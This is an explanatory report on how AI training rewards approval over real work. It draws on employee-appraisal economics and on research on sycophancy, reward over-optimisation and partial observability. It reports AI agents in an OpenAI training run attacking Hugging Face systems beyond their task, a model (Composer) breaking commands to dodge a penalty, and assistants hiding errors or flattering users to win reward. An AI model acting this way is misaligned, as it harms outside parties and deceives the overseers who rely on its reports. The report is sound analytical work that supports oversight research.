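A review can begin only after somebody has noticed a failure. Hugging Face detected the break-in and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI connected the break-in with its own agents on 20 July, after an alert about other activity led it to investigate. It searched old training runs only after that, and found misconduct it had missed. A less noticeable failure with no outside victim might never have prompted that search.

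Reviews also give poor estimates of how often a failure happens. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack joined the attack, but METR's transcripts came only from agents that had used the board. OpenAI has not published the total number of agents it ran. If it ran 30,000, the 700 attackers would be about 2% of them. Even an exact rate would apply only to these conditions, with many impossible tasks and some safeguards switched off. OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have caught the activity more than a day before the break-in, but judging whether the monitor is practical also requires knowing how often it raises an alarm over harmless runs.

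When several causes act together, a review can list them but usually can't rank them. The impossible tasks, the large budgets, the shared service and the habits that training had rewarded may all have been necessary. If so, removing any one of them would have prevented the attack, and it makes no sense to ask what share each contributed. OpenAI had the same difficulty with the GPT-4o update, which combined several changes. To measure how much each cause matters, a developer has to rerun the evaluation and change one thing at a time. In preliminary tests by OpenAI, the agents' tendency to attack systems outside their task fell more than a hundredfold when the company added the instructions and surrounding software from its commercial products. This suggests a useful safeguard, but OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together, and the tests don't show what would have happened if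 it had removed the impossible tasks instead.

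## How employees win good appraisals without better work

Employers relied on approval long before developers began training AI systems on it. In many jobs nobody can count the output, so once or twice a year a manager writes an appraisal that affects the employee's pay and chances of promotion. The employee can earn a good appraisal by working better, or by concentrating on whatever the manager sees and likes. Economists have built simple models of when employees benefit from pleasing their manager. Much of their reasoning also applies to trained AI systems, because it depends on the reward and very little on human psychology.

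In 1975 the management scholar Steven Kerr described the general mistake in "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B". Universities, for example, hope that professors will teach well but promote them for their research. A software company makes the same mistake if it hopes for careful code review but rewards engineers for the number of changes they review. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008) argues that later research narrowed Kerr's point to bonus plans and neglected the other ways companies influence behaviour.

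### Effort moves to what the employer measures

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out what an employer should do when it can measure only part of a job. Suppose a company can count the changes an engineer reviews but can't tell how thoroughly she tests them. If she doesn't mind risk to her income, and does some testing even without a bonus for it, their formula for the best bonus per extra hour of reviewing reduces to

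bonus = B₁ − k · B₂

where B₁ is what an extra hour of reviewing is worth to the company, B₂ is what an extra hour of testing is worth, and k is the testing time she gives up for each extra hour of reviewing. Say the two are worth $60 and $100, and an hour of reviewing costs half an hour of testing. The best bonus is then only $10. If it costs 0.8 hours of testing, the answer is −$20, and the company should pay her to review less.

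Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a more extreme result. A builder might be content to work a certain number of hours for a fixed fee, and not care how he divides them between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and taking care over details, which she can't. Any bonus for punctuality would then lead him to spend all his hours on speed. If careless work is worth nothing to her, she should offer no bonus. Real builders take some pride in their work, so they seldom put all their effort into speed, but the result helps to explain why so many people earn a fixed salary. People may also manipulate the measure directly. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who gave her pupils answers to a state test to improve her own performance rating.

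Fixed pay works because people do some of the job without a bonus. In reinforcement learning, giving every output the same score would leave the algorithm nothing to learn from. The closest equivalent to fixed pay is a higher penalty for drifting from the original model, which preserves more of its earlier behaviour.

### Time spent on the person who decides

An employee can also try to sway the decision-maker. Milgrom (1988), in *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design*, argues that because changing jobs is costly, employees have a lot to gain or lose from decisions that managers make after hiring them, so they waste valuable time trying to influence those decisions. Milgrom and Roberts (1990) call the resulting losses influence costs.

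Milgrom's remedy is to give managers less discretion, especially over decisions that matter a lot to employees but little to the organisation. One example is promotion by seniority, which sometimes promotes the wrong person but which employees can't influence by flattering the boss. In *Favoritism in Organizations*, Prendergast and Topel similarly conclude that when managers have favourites, firms will loosen the link between pay and performance and adopt bureaucratic procedures they know to be inefficient, because checking managers' decisions directly causes other problems. For example, a manager who expects her superior to compare her ratings with his own impressions has a reason to find out what those impressions are and repeat them.

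Advice can be slanted even when the adviser wants nothing for herself. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) studies an adviser who shares her manager's goals, except that she ignores what he would gain by turning down every option. Suppose an engineer thinks an unfamiliar database would suit a project best, but expects the manager to cancel the project if she proposes it. She recommends the conventional one, although both would have been better off with the unfamiliar one.

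### Why employees repeat the manager's opinion

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that a company can create yes-men just by paying people to find things out. *Why Yes Men*, a blog post, explains the basic model. A manager wants to know some number and has a rough estimate of it. An employee can get a better estimate by working at it. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the manager can judge her work only by comparing her answer with his own, so he pays her more the closer the two answers are.

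Suppose a manager asks an engineer how many days the company would need to recover from losing its main data centre. His own estimate is 10 days, with a typical error (standard deviation) of 6 days. She investigates and estimates 20 days, with a typical error of 3. Their errors are independent, and neither has any other information. If her pay falls with the square of the gap between her answer and his, she earns most by giving her best prediction of his estimate.

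| What she knows about his estimate | Her best estimate of the truth | The answer that pays best |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 days | 20 days |
| A hint that it is 10, with a typical error of 6.7 days | 19 days | 15 days |
| That it is exactly 10 | 18 days | 10 days |

When an employee knows nothing about her manager's view, her own estimate is also her best guess at his, because both are trying to estimate the same number. Paying her to match his estimate then encourages both honesty and hard work. A hint about his view changes this, because she should give it only a 10% weight when estimating the truth but a 50% weight when predicting his estimate. Once she knows his estimate exactly, investigating adds nothing to her pay, so she has no reason to do it.

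The manager is also worse off than if he had never asked. If he treats her "10 days" as an independent estimate, he will think the typical error of their combined figure is 2.7 days, when it is still 6. He can't easily correct for this, because he doesn't know how much she guessed about his opinion.

An annotator who thinks a fault is in the cache rewards agreement in the same way when she rates an assistant's diagnosis. If the prompt contains her opinion, the assistant is in the same position as the engineer who knows the manager's exact number.

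Prendergast concludes that firms may do better to give up incentive pay to keep employees honest, even though this weakens their reason to work. The dilemma disappears if the true number comes out later, because the manager can then pay for accuracy. The seeded-error tests described earlier, which plant faults in code, have the same advantage because somebody knows the right answer in advance.

Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, objects that firms which rely on yes-men lose money and tend to go bankrupt, so the real problem lies in government. Competition probably limits the damage, but a firm's losses emerge slowly and reflect all its decisions together, so a manager may never find out which of his staff were only repeating his views.

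### What appraisals measure

*Set up for a Fall* cites field studies that link ingratiation at work, such as flattery and agreeing with someone's opinions, to better evaluations, higher pay and career advancement. Westphal and Stern found that managers and directors who ingratiated themselves with the chief executive of a large company were more likely to get that executive's recommendation for a seat on another board. It is hard to tell from these studies how much of the benefit came from ingratiation rather than ability, since a person who reads her boss well may also be good at reading customers.

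Ratings also depend heavily on who gives them. In 2000, Scullen, Mount and Goff analysed ratings of about 4,500 managers in two datasets. Seven people had rated each manager: two bosses, two peers, two subordinates and the manager herself. The individual rater's own tendencies, such as being generous to everyone, accounted for 62% of the variation in one dataset and 53% in the other. The manager's performance accounted for 21% and 25%. Even those lower figures may be too high, because the method infers performance from what raters agree on, so a manager who charmed all her colleagues would count as a good one. But some of the variation attributed to raters may reflect real knowledge of the manager's work, since a peer and a boss see different parts of the job.

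*Supervisors and Performance Management Systems* (2017) found that supervisors at a Scandinavian service company also differed widely in how they rated subordinates of similar quality. Its model allows for two explanations: some supervisors are more lenient, and some get more work out of their teams.

Managers sometimes give inaccurate ratings on purpose. For a 1987 article, Longenecker, Sims and Gioia interviewed 60 executives, who described raising a rating to avoid a confrontation or to keep a damaging remark off someone's permanent record. They also described lowering one to shock an employee into working harder or to encourage her to leave. Interviews can't show how common this is. A paid annotator has less reason to misrate a language model on purpose, because she doesn't have to work alongside it afterwards.

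In *The Provision of Incentives in Firms*, Prendergast (1999) reviewed the research and found that there was considerable evidence that people respond to performance pay, but that little was known about how incentives work for people whose output is hard to measure.

### Three remedies

Many companies collect ratings from bosses, peers and subordinates instead of relying on one manager. The figures from Scullen and colleagues show why this might help. If performance explains 21% of the variation in a single rating and the other 79% varies independently from rater to rater, averaging five ratings reduces the 79 to about 16, so performance explains 21 / (21 + 16), or 57%, of the variation in the averages. But averaging doesn't reduce a bias that all five raters share, such as a liking for confident people.

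More accurate ratings don't necessarily lead to better work. In 2005 Smither, London and Reilly combined 24 studies that followed people after they received ratings from several sources, and found that later ratings generally improved only slightly. The studies measured improvement by further ratings, so some of it may have come from people learning what the raters liked.

Another remedy is to make people explain how they reached a decision, instead of judging them only by how it turned out. Lerner and Tetlock's 1999 review of accountability research, most of it laboratory experiments, found that people who know their audience's views tend to move towards them, and people who have already committed themselves tend to defend what they did. People think more self-critically if they learn, before making up their minds, that they will answer to a well-informed audience whose views they don't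 know and which cares about accuracy and about how they decided. In some experiments, though, the extra thought led people to give weight to irrelevant details. An engineer who has to document her method may also learn to write convincing documentation.

*Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior* (de Janvry, He and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which uncertainty about the evaluator affected people's careers. The researchers worked with two Chinese provinces that employed 3,785 graduates as junior civil servants on two-year contracts. Each graduate reported to two supervisors, and most wanted a permanent job, which required a good evaluation. The researchers randomly chose one of the two supervisors as the evaluator. They told two thirds of the graduates which one it was at the start of the year. They told the rest that it could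 be either, with equal chances, and revealed the choice only at the end of the year.

A simplified version of their model shows why this should matter. Suppose an hour on work that both supervisors value earns 0.8 points from each, and an hour spent pleasing one supervisor earns 1 point from him and none from the other. A graduate who knows which supervisor will evaluate her does best by pleasing him. If she doesn't know, pleasing either one earns 0.5 points on average, so she does better with the work both value.

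The results fitted this prediction. When graduates knew which supervisor would evaluate them, that supervisor rated them 0.24 standard deviations higher than the other supervisor did. When they didn't know, there was no clear difference between the two ratings. Colleagues, whose opinions had no effect on promotion, rated the graduates who didn't know 0.22 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who did. The graduates who didn't know also earned 2.3% more, which the researchers attribute to bonuses for things like attendance and overtime.

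The evaluators' own scores barely changed, so a province that looked only at those scores would have seen almost no benefit from hiding the evaluator's identity. The colleagues' ratings were also an imperfect standard, since on average 71% of colleagues placed a graduate in the top 10% of the organisation. The higher bonuses are useful supporting evidence because they depended on separate records.

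The researchers found clear evidence that graduates tried to please the evaluator by putting more effort into tasks he had assigned, but only suggestive evidence that they did him personal favours. Hiding the evaluator's identity still leaves some opportunities for gaming. If long reports impress both supervisors, a graduate can write them without knowing which supervisor will evaluate her. Rotating the people who review an AI system has the same weakness, and would do little about errors that none of them can recognise.

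### Where an AI system differs from an employee

| | Employee | AI system | Detecting gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | Perhaps hundreds of pieces of work a year | Possibly millions of outputs in training, and reruns on request | Easier, if the developer uses reruns |
| Career concerns | Wants a good reputation with future employers | Has no later job to protect | Little direct effect |
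| Legal liability | May face dismissal or prosecution for fraud | Can't be sued, though its developer or user may be | Little direct effect |
| Shared norms | Colleagues may disapprove and report her | Other agents may join in | Harder |
| Copies | Colleagues have different weaknesses | Copies have the same weaknesses | Harder at first, then easier |
| Internal records | Her thoughts are private | The developer can store its reasoning and actions | Easier |

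Training is more likely than an employee to turn up tricks because it involves many more attempts. Suppose an accidental quirk of wording wins undeserved approval and turns up once in 10,000 reports. An employee who writes 200 reports a year would stumble on it about once in 50 years. A training run with a million outputs would produce it about 100 times, even before reinforcement made it more common. People can also reason their way to a trick or learn it from a colleague, so the real difference is smaller.

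Being able to rerun a task also helps developers supervise an AI system. They can run it with and without the user's opinion, whereas an employee would remember her first attempt.

Career concerns and legal liability mainly affect how often gaming happens. *Career Concerns Incentives* (2009) describes the usual theory that a manager works harder because potential employers will use her results to judge her ability. That may tempt her to make her results look better than they are, but she also risks her reputation if someone discovers a trick years later. A developer may withdraw a model that cheats, but this doesn't discourage cheating during training unless the score includes a penalty for it. Without these deterrents a model may cheat more often than a person would, but it may also hide its cheating less. Composer, for instance, didn't try to hide the broken commands that let it avoid a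 penalty.

Employers also rely on staff to report one another, but they can't assume that AI agents will do so. Hardly any of the agents in the transcripts METR searched after OpenAI's July incident had considered reporting another agent, and hundreds joined the attack.

It is harder to find a flaw by comparing opinions when they come from copies of the same model. If two engineers each miss 40% of faulty changes, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 16%. Two copies of a model with the same blind spot will both miss the same 40%, and their agreement may reassure the manager. Once somebody finds the flaw, however, the developer knows to look for it in every copy and can correct them all with one update, whereas catching one dishonest employee reveals little about the others.

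Internal records probably give the biggest advantage in detecting gaming. De Janvry and colleagues needed a large experiment partly because employees have reason to hide attempts to please an evaluator, and because hard work and friendliness can have innocent motives. METR, by contrast, could read the agents' reasoning about their scorer. Such records can mislead, but a developer can check them against system logs that the model can't edit.

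## How training amplifies reviewers' biases

If reviewers lean towards agreement, training can make a model agree with users more often without the model having to work out what anyone thinks. Shapira and colleagues derived formulas for how much agreement changes.

### From a preference to a habit

In the earlier example, an engineer blames the cache for a fault in a database query, and the assistant can agree with her or correct her. Reviewers who compare one answer of each kind pick the agreeing one 73% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward-model formula given earlier, agreeing answers therefore score ln(0.73 / 0.27) ≈ 1 point higher than correcting ones.

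In its ideal form, RLHF multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. β is the optimisation pressure, and equals 1/λ in the RLHF formula given earlier. If agreeing earns 1 point more reward than correcting, a pressure of 1 multiplies the odds of agreeing by e, or about 2.72. For an assistant that agreed 30% of the time before training, agreement then has a weight of 0.30 × 2.72 = 0.82 and correction a weight of 0.70, so the assistant agrees 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.70) = 54% of the time.

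| Agreement before training | At pressure 1 | At pressure 2 | At pressure 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 54% | 76% | 98% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 60% |

At a pressure of 5, the first assistant hardly ever corrects the engineer, although reviewers preferred the correction in more than a quarter of their comparisons. The second assistant was correctly confident from the start that the cache was not at fault, so it gave few agreeing answers for training to reinforce. Shapira and colleagues write that such confidence effectively eliminates the amplification, but in this example that is true only under light pressure.

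Their general result covers rewards that vary from answer to answer:

agreement after training − agreement before = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z

A is 1 if an answer agrees with the false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Z is the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's answers. Cov is the covariance of A and e^(βr), which is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Agreement rises exactly when agreeing answers have a larger average weight e^(βr) than correcting ones. For the first assistant at pressure 1, the covariance is 0.815 − 0.30 × 1.515 = 0.361. Dividing by Z = 1.515 gives the rise of 24 percentage points, from 30% to 54%.

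The weight grows exponentially with the reward, so a few answers with very high rewards can determine the result. Suppose every correction now scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth is charming and scores 3. Corrections have the higher average reward, and at a pressure of 0.5 agreement falls from 30% to 26%. At a pressure of 2 it rises to 71%, because the charming answers have more total weight than all the others. A developer who checked for sycophancy only after training at the lower pressure would conclude that the reward discouraged it.

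For best-of-N selection, which delivers the highest-scoring of N answers, the formula is

change in agreement = N · Cov(A, U^(N−1))

Here U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the answer in question, so U^(N−1) is the chance that none of the N − 1 other candidates scores higher. Only the ranking of the scores affects which answer is selected, so if every agreeing answer scores even 0.01 higher than every correcting one, the selected answer agrees whenever at least one candidate does. An assistant that agrees 30% of the time would then agree 76% of the time with four candidates. One that agrees 1% of the time would agree 4% of the time with four candidates and 47% with 64. In practice the two groups' scores overlap, so agreement rises more slowly as candidates are added.

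### How often the reward favours agreement

To test how common this is, Shapira and colleagues used prompts drawn mainly from TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, two sets of factual questions. Some prompts added a wrong suggestion, such as "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." Others challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that supported the user and 64 that put accuracy first. They then scored all the answers with three public reward models of roughly 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

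On about 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. The share was similar for all three reward models, so a larger model did not reduce it. In best-of-N selection on a different model, sycophancy rose with N on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

The 30% to 40% figure may partly reflect style. The agreeing answers came from a model instructed to be supportive, and a reward model may score answers with an encouraging tone higher whatever their content. Also, in at least one prompt, about the model's favourite colour, agreeing with the user isn't a mistake.

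The researchers also compared two public versions of a language model, from before and after reinforcement learning, and found more sycophancy in the later one. This only partly fits the theory, because the reward favoured correction on most prompts. The remaining prompts could still have produced an overall increase if their reward gaps were larger or the model was less sure of the facts. But the researchers had not trained either version themselves, so something else in the training may have caused the increase.

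### A penalty for agreeing

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction to the reward that stops training from increasing sycophancy. When the user's belief is false, the developer subtracts a penalty c from the reward of any answer that agrees with it:

corrected reward = r − c · A, where c = max(0, ln(m₁ / m₀) / β)

Here m₁ and m₀ are the average weights e^(βr) of agreeing and correcting answers, respectively. In the first example their ratio is e^β, so c is 1. The penalty exactly cancels the reward gap, and the assistant still agrees 30% of the time. Among models that agree no more often than the starting model, the one trained on this penalised reward is closest to the model that ordinary RLHF would have produced. It therefore keeps as much as possible of what else training taught, but it doesn't reduce the original 30% rate of agreement.

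To apply the penalty, the developer has to know whether the user's belief is false and whether the answer agrees with it. If she can't tell whether the belief is false, she would also penalise the assistant for agreeing with an engineer who is right about the cache. She could use questions with known answers, but then she could also reward correct answers directly, and the training still might not carry over to questions whose answers nobody has checked. A separate penalty for every prompt is also impractical, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single penalty for all prompts. This keeps sycophancy from rising on average, though it may still rise on some prompts.

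Detecting agreement is hard too, because an assistant can endorse a belief by what it leaves out. Suppose the detector misses the one in ten agreeing answers that only hint that the engineer is right, so those answers keep their full reward. With c at 1 and a pressure of 2, agreement rises from 30% to 41%, and the share of agreeing answers that only hint rises from 10% to 45%. If the developer's monitoring used the same detector, it would show agreement falling.

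Shapira and colleagues did not test their version of the penalty, but they cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

### Do reviewers prefer agreement?

The amplification starts from a bias in the reviewers' comparisons, and Anthropic published early evidence of one. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) began by showing that five assistants of the time were sycophantic. When a user asked whether it was sure, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. They then looked for a cause in 15,000 of Anthropic's published human comparisons. They had GPT-4 describe how the two responses in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's views, and fitted a statistical model to predict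 which one the reviewer had preferred.

Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which response reviewers chose, but no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. If reviewers prefer agreement 56% of the time, the reward gap is only 0.24, which would raise agreement from 30% to 35% at a pressure of 1 and to 41% at a pressure of 2. Reviewers also preferred truthful responses, so an assistant that agrees with a false belief loses that advantage. When Sharma and colleagues optimised responses against the reward model for Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

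Newer work makes a general preference for flattery look less likely. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) counted how often people preferred the more agreeable response in three sets of comparisons. A separate model rated how far each response supported or challenged the user's claim, and judged whether the claim was valid. The figures below are the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable response, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

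| Dataset | Who made the comparisons | All claims | False moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Crowdworkers | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

In all three datasets, the two responses were most often equally agreeable. Much of the preference for agreement appeared in cases where the user was right and agreement was appropriate, but a reward model could still learn from these cases that agreement is good in general. On false moral and interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favoured agreement, while Community Alignment's annotators leaned slightly against it. A developer's choice of reviewers and instructions may therefore matter more than any universal preference for agreement.

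These counts don't show which way training would push a model. According to Shapira and colleagues, the direction under light training pressure depends on the average log-odds of agreeing answers beating correcting ones, which give extra weight to lopsided results. Suppose that 85% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 15%, which are embarrassingly wrong, win only 5% of the time. Agreeing answers win 52% of all comparisons, but their average log-odds are about −0.1, so the learned reward slightly favours correction.

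Shapira and colleagues suggest that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. If she believes the cache is at fault, an answer that agrees looks correct to her, and she may choose it without wanting flattery. Users who rate a chatbot's replies, as they did for the GPT-4o update, are always judging answers to their own prompts. A separate reviewer who doesn't share the belief would be less likely to make this mistake. The strong result for Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions, is consistent with this idea but doesn't test it, because the datasets differ in many other ways.

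### Reviewers who don't notice a swap

Reviewers' preferences may also be less settled than they appear in the data. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) borrows a method from psychology called choice blindness, in which an experimenter secretly swaps a person's choice and asks her to explain it. In the original version, people chose between photographs of faces and failed to notice 87% of the swaps.

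Wu recruited 50 people online, and each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After some choices, participants saw a new page with a response labelled as the one they had selected, and were asked why it was better. Four times per person, it was actually the response they had rejected. Participants did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is known as the morning star, then saw a response that called Lucifer a planet and praised it as "specific and accurate".

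The experiment suggests that a reviewer's written explanation is poor evidence that the recorded choice was hers, and that many of her preferences were weak. Wu found that the participants' choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time. But the experiment doesn't show that 91% of preference labels are wrong. The swap came after participants had chosen, when the page no longer showed the two responses side by side. Some participants' explanations matched the response they had really chosen, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, so some may have noticed something without saying so.

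In a separate experiment, Wu randomly swapped some of the labels in Anthropic's dataset and trained reward models on the result. For a model with 86 million parameters, swapping 16% of the labels halved the average score gap between preferred and rejected responses. For a model with 2 billion parameters, it took 33%. Swapping 10% of the labels reduced accuracy, the share of pairs that the reward model ranked as reviewers had, by only 0.9 percentage points.

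The Bradley–Terry formula shows why labelling mistakes can shrink the gap between two answers' scores without changing accuracy. Swapping a quarter of the labels at random turns a 73% preference into one of 61.5%, which cuts the learned gap from 1 to 0.47. The preferred answer still gets the higher score, so accuracy on that pair stays the same. Random mistakes therefore weaken a reward model's signal long before they reverse the ranking. Reviewers' real mistakes are probably concentrated in close comparisons, where they seem to do more damage. When Wu swapped the 30% of labels where the two responses were closest in score, the reward models lost nearly all of their signal, whereas swapping the 30% with the largest differences left it mostly intact.

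Wu also used the damaged reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses. When half of the labels were swapped, the data contained no information about what people prefer, and the selected responses were no better than random ones. The reward model's scores for them still rose as the number of candidates grew. That would happen with any scorer, because the highest of 64 scores tends to be higher than the highest of four.

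### Judging models can carry the bias too

Many developers now have a model make some of the comparisons. Wu also tested models as judges and found them easy to sway. After a model had chosen one response, the experimenter said that the other was much better and asked it to reconsider. The median switching rate across 13 models was 91%.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied what happens when such a judge provides the reward. They had Claude Opus write grading instructions for 20 desirable qualities, such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy, but some encouraged it anyway. Those for social harmony rewarded responses that avoid contentious corrections even if the user has the facts wrong. For each quality, they trained one small model (3 billion parameters) with a judge that favoured it and another with a judge that favoured its opposite. They then measured how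 often each model agreed when it should have objected.

| Training steps | Extra inappropriate agreement when the judge favoured the quality |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 points |
| 250 | 1.1 points |
| 500 | 1.7 points |
| 1,000 | 3.0 points |

By the end, the difference had the same sign for all 20 qualities. This is fairly direct evidence of amplification, because the difference kept growing while the instructions stayed the same. However, the researchers had picked these qualities because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, and 20 qualities chosen at random produced differences in both directions. Three points is also a small effect. In the same paper, placing a short description of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models, without further training.

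### Optimising too hard

The covariance formula takes the reward as given, and the researchers' explanation of that reward assumes a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons. A real reward model also has errors of its own, and optimisation exploits those too. Researchers call the result over-optimisation and often cite Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

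Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human reviewers. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then optimised against a proxy and used the gold model to check whether the outputs had improved.

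The gold score rose at first and later fell. Its gain R depended on d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised model and the starting one:

- for best-of-N selection, R = d(a − b · d)
- for reinforcement learning, R = d(a − b · ln d)

The constant a describes the early gain, and b describes how quickly errors in the proxy reduce it. With best-of-N selection, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it falls to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it also predicted the results for up to 60,000. This is good evidence that the formula wasn't just a convenient fit to the original data.

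Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The penalty used in RLHF for drifting from the starting model acted much like stopping the training early, and it brought no measurable improvement in the gold score at any given distance from that model. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

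The same problem occurs in some newer methods that train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Correcting for the methods' tendency to favour long answers did not stop the decline and may have made it worse.

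Gao and colleagues found no clear rule for how much pressure a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the largest possible gain in quality is roughly proportional to

√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence that the developer allows. Whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit. If K is too small, the developer wastes some of what the comparisons could have taught the model, and if K is too large, she risks over-optimising. The best K therefore grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data.

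Aouad and colleagues tested the part of the formula about data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula fitted the peak gains closely, but a plain logarithm did about as well for the smallest proxies, so the exact curve is uncertain. With either curve, extra data soon add little. If gains follow √ln M, 500 times as many comparisons raise the peak gain by only about 40%, and doubling the data from 300,000 adds less than 3%.

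In both sets of experiments the gold model counts as the truth, so the decline measures only how badly the proxy copied it. Human reviewers have biases of their own, and a reward model trained on more comparisons from the same people would reproduce those biases more exactly, along with any errors the reviewers can't see. A developer with plenty of data could then optimise further before over-optimisation set in, and by the covariance formula that extra optimisation can make the assistant agree with the engineer about her cache even more often.

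## When reviewers cannot see the error

Reviewers can prefer a wrong answer even when they have everything they need to judge it, and often they have less. An engineer who reviews a coding assistant's work may read the changed lines, a summary and a log, while the assistant has run hundreds of commands she never sees. Even if her judgement is unbiased, training on her verdicts rewards whatever makes the visible part look good.

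*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) presents a mathematical model of this problem. The assistant knows everything that happened, but the reviewer sees only part of it, such as a log file. She assigns a probability to each course of events that could have produced that log and works out the average value of the work. When she compares two pieces of work, her choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with these averages in place of the true values. The developer then runs ordinary RLHF as if she had seen everything.

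With unlimited comparisons, the reward model learns the apparent value of each piece of work, which is how good it looks to her. For any course of events, Lang and colleagues define two errors:

overestimation error E⁺ = max(0, apparent value − true value)

underestimation error E⁻ = max(0, true value − apparent value)

Averaged over everything an assistant does, this gives

apparent value = true value + E⁺ − E⁻

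Now compare the assistant whose work looks best with the assistant whose work is best. If these are different assistants, the first has a higher apparent value and a lower true value. The errors must make up the difference, so reviewers overestimate its work more, underestimate it less, or both. Each possibility has a name:

- **Deceptive inflation** means that reviewers overestimate the assistant's work more than they would overestimate the best assistant's, and that its work looks better as a result.
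- **Overjustification** means that reviewers underestimate its work less, but the work is worse. The assistant has spent effort on looking good at the expense of the task.

The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log, but it makes no assumption about the assistant's intentions.

### A missing error message

In an example from Lang and colleagues, an assistant installs a graphics driver and can then try to install a second package, which may fail. It can run the second installation normally, so that the log records success or failure, or it can discard any error messages. A success appears in the log either way. If the assistant hides a failure, the log shows only the driver, as it would if the assistant hadn't tried the second installation. The reviewer then has to guess which happened.

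Installing the driver earns 1 point, installing the second package earns another 10, and failing to install the second package loses 5. Suppose that hiding a failure loses another 5 points and that the second installation works half the time.

| What the assistant does | True value | Apparent value if she thinks there is a 20% chance that a silent log hides a failure | Apparent value if she thinks there is a 60% chance |
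|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after the driver | 1 | −1 | −5 |
| Tries the second package and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries the second package and hides errors | 1 | 5 | 3 |

A trusting reviewer assumes that most silent logs mean the assistant didn't try, which is better than failing. The assistant that hides its errors therefore looks best to her, and she overrates it by 4 points on average. A more suspicious reviewer prefers the assistant that logs its errors. With these numbers, the preference switches at a suspicion of 50%. In general, it switches at 5 / (5 + r), where r is the extra loss from hiding a failure.

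But suspicion can also make training favour the wrong action. Suppose the second installation works only one time in five. The assistant should then stop after the driver, which has a value of 1, because trying the installation and logging any errors has an average value of −1. At 60% suspicion, however, reviewers value stopping at −5, hiding errors at −1.8 and logging them at −1. Training then favours an attempt that usually fails, because the logged failure proves that the assistant hid nothing, a problem called overjustification. At 20% suspicion, training favours hiding errors again. No level of suspicion makes stopping look best here, because an attempt with hidden errors leaves a better log than stopping if it works and the same log if it fails.

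Overjustification can also mean giving too much information. In a second example, the log records errors but not successes, so when no errors appear, a distrustful reviewer assumes the assistant skipped the job. The assistant learns to print a long, detailed log that the reviewer would rather not read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

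The model keeps the reviewer's suspicion fixed, which is probably too pessimistic. A real engineer who discovered a few hidden failures would start to distrust logs that show no errors. If she reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the assistant behaved, apparent and true value would be the same on average, though the researchers call this case unrealistic. The model is also too optimistic in one way, because it leaves out anything the assistant tells the reviewer directly, such as a booking assistant's claim that a failed booking went through.

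### Correcting for the reviewer's beliefs

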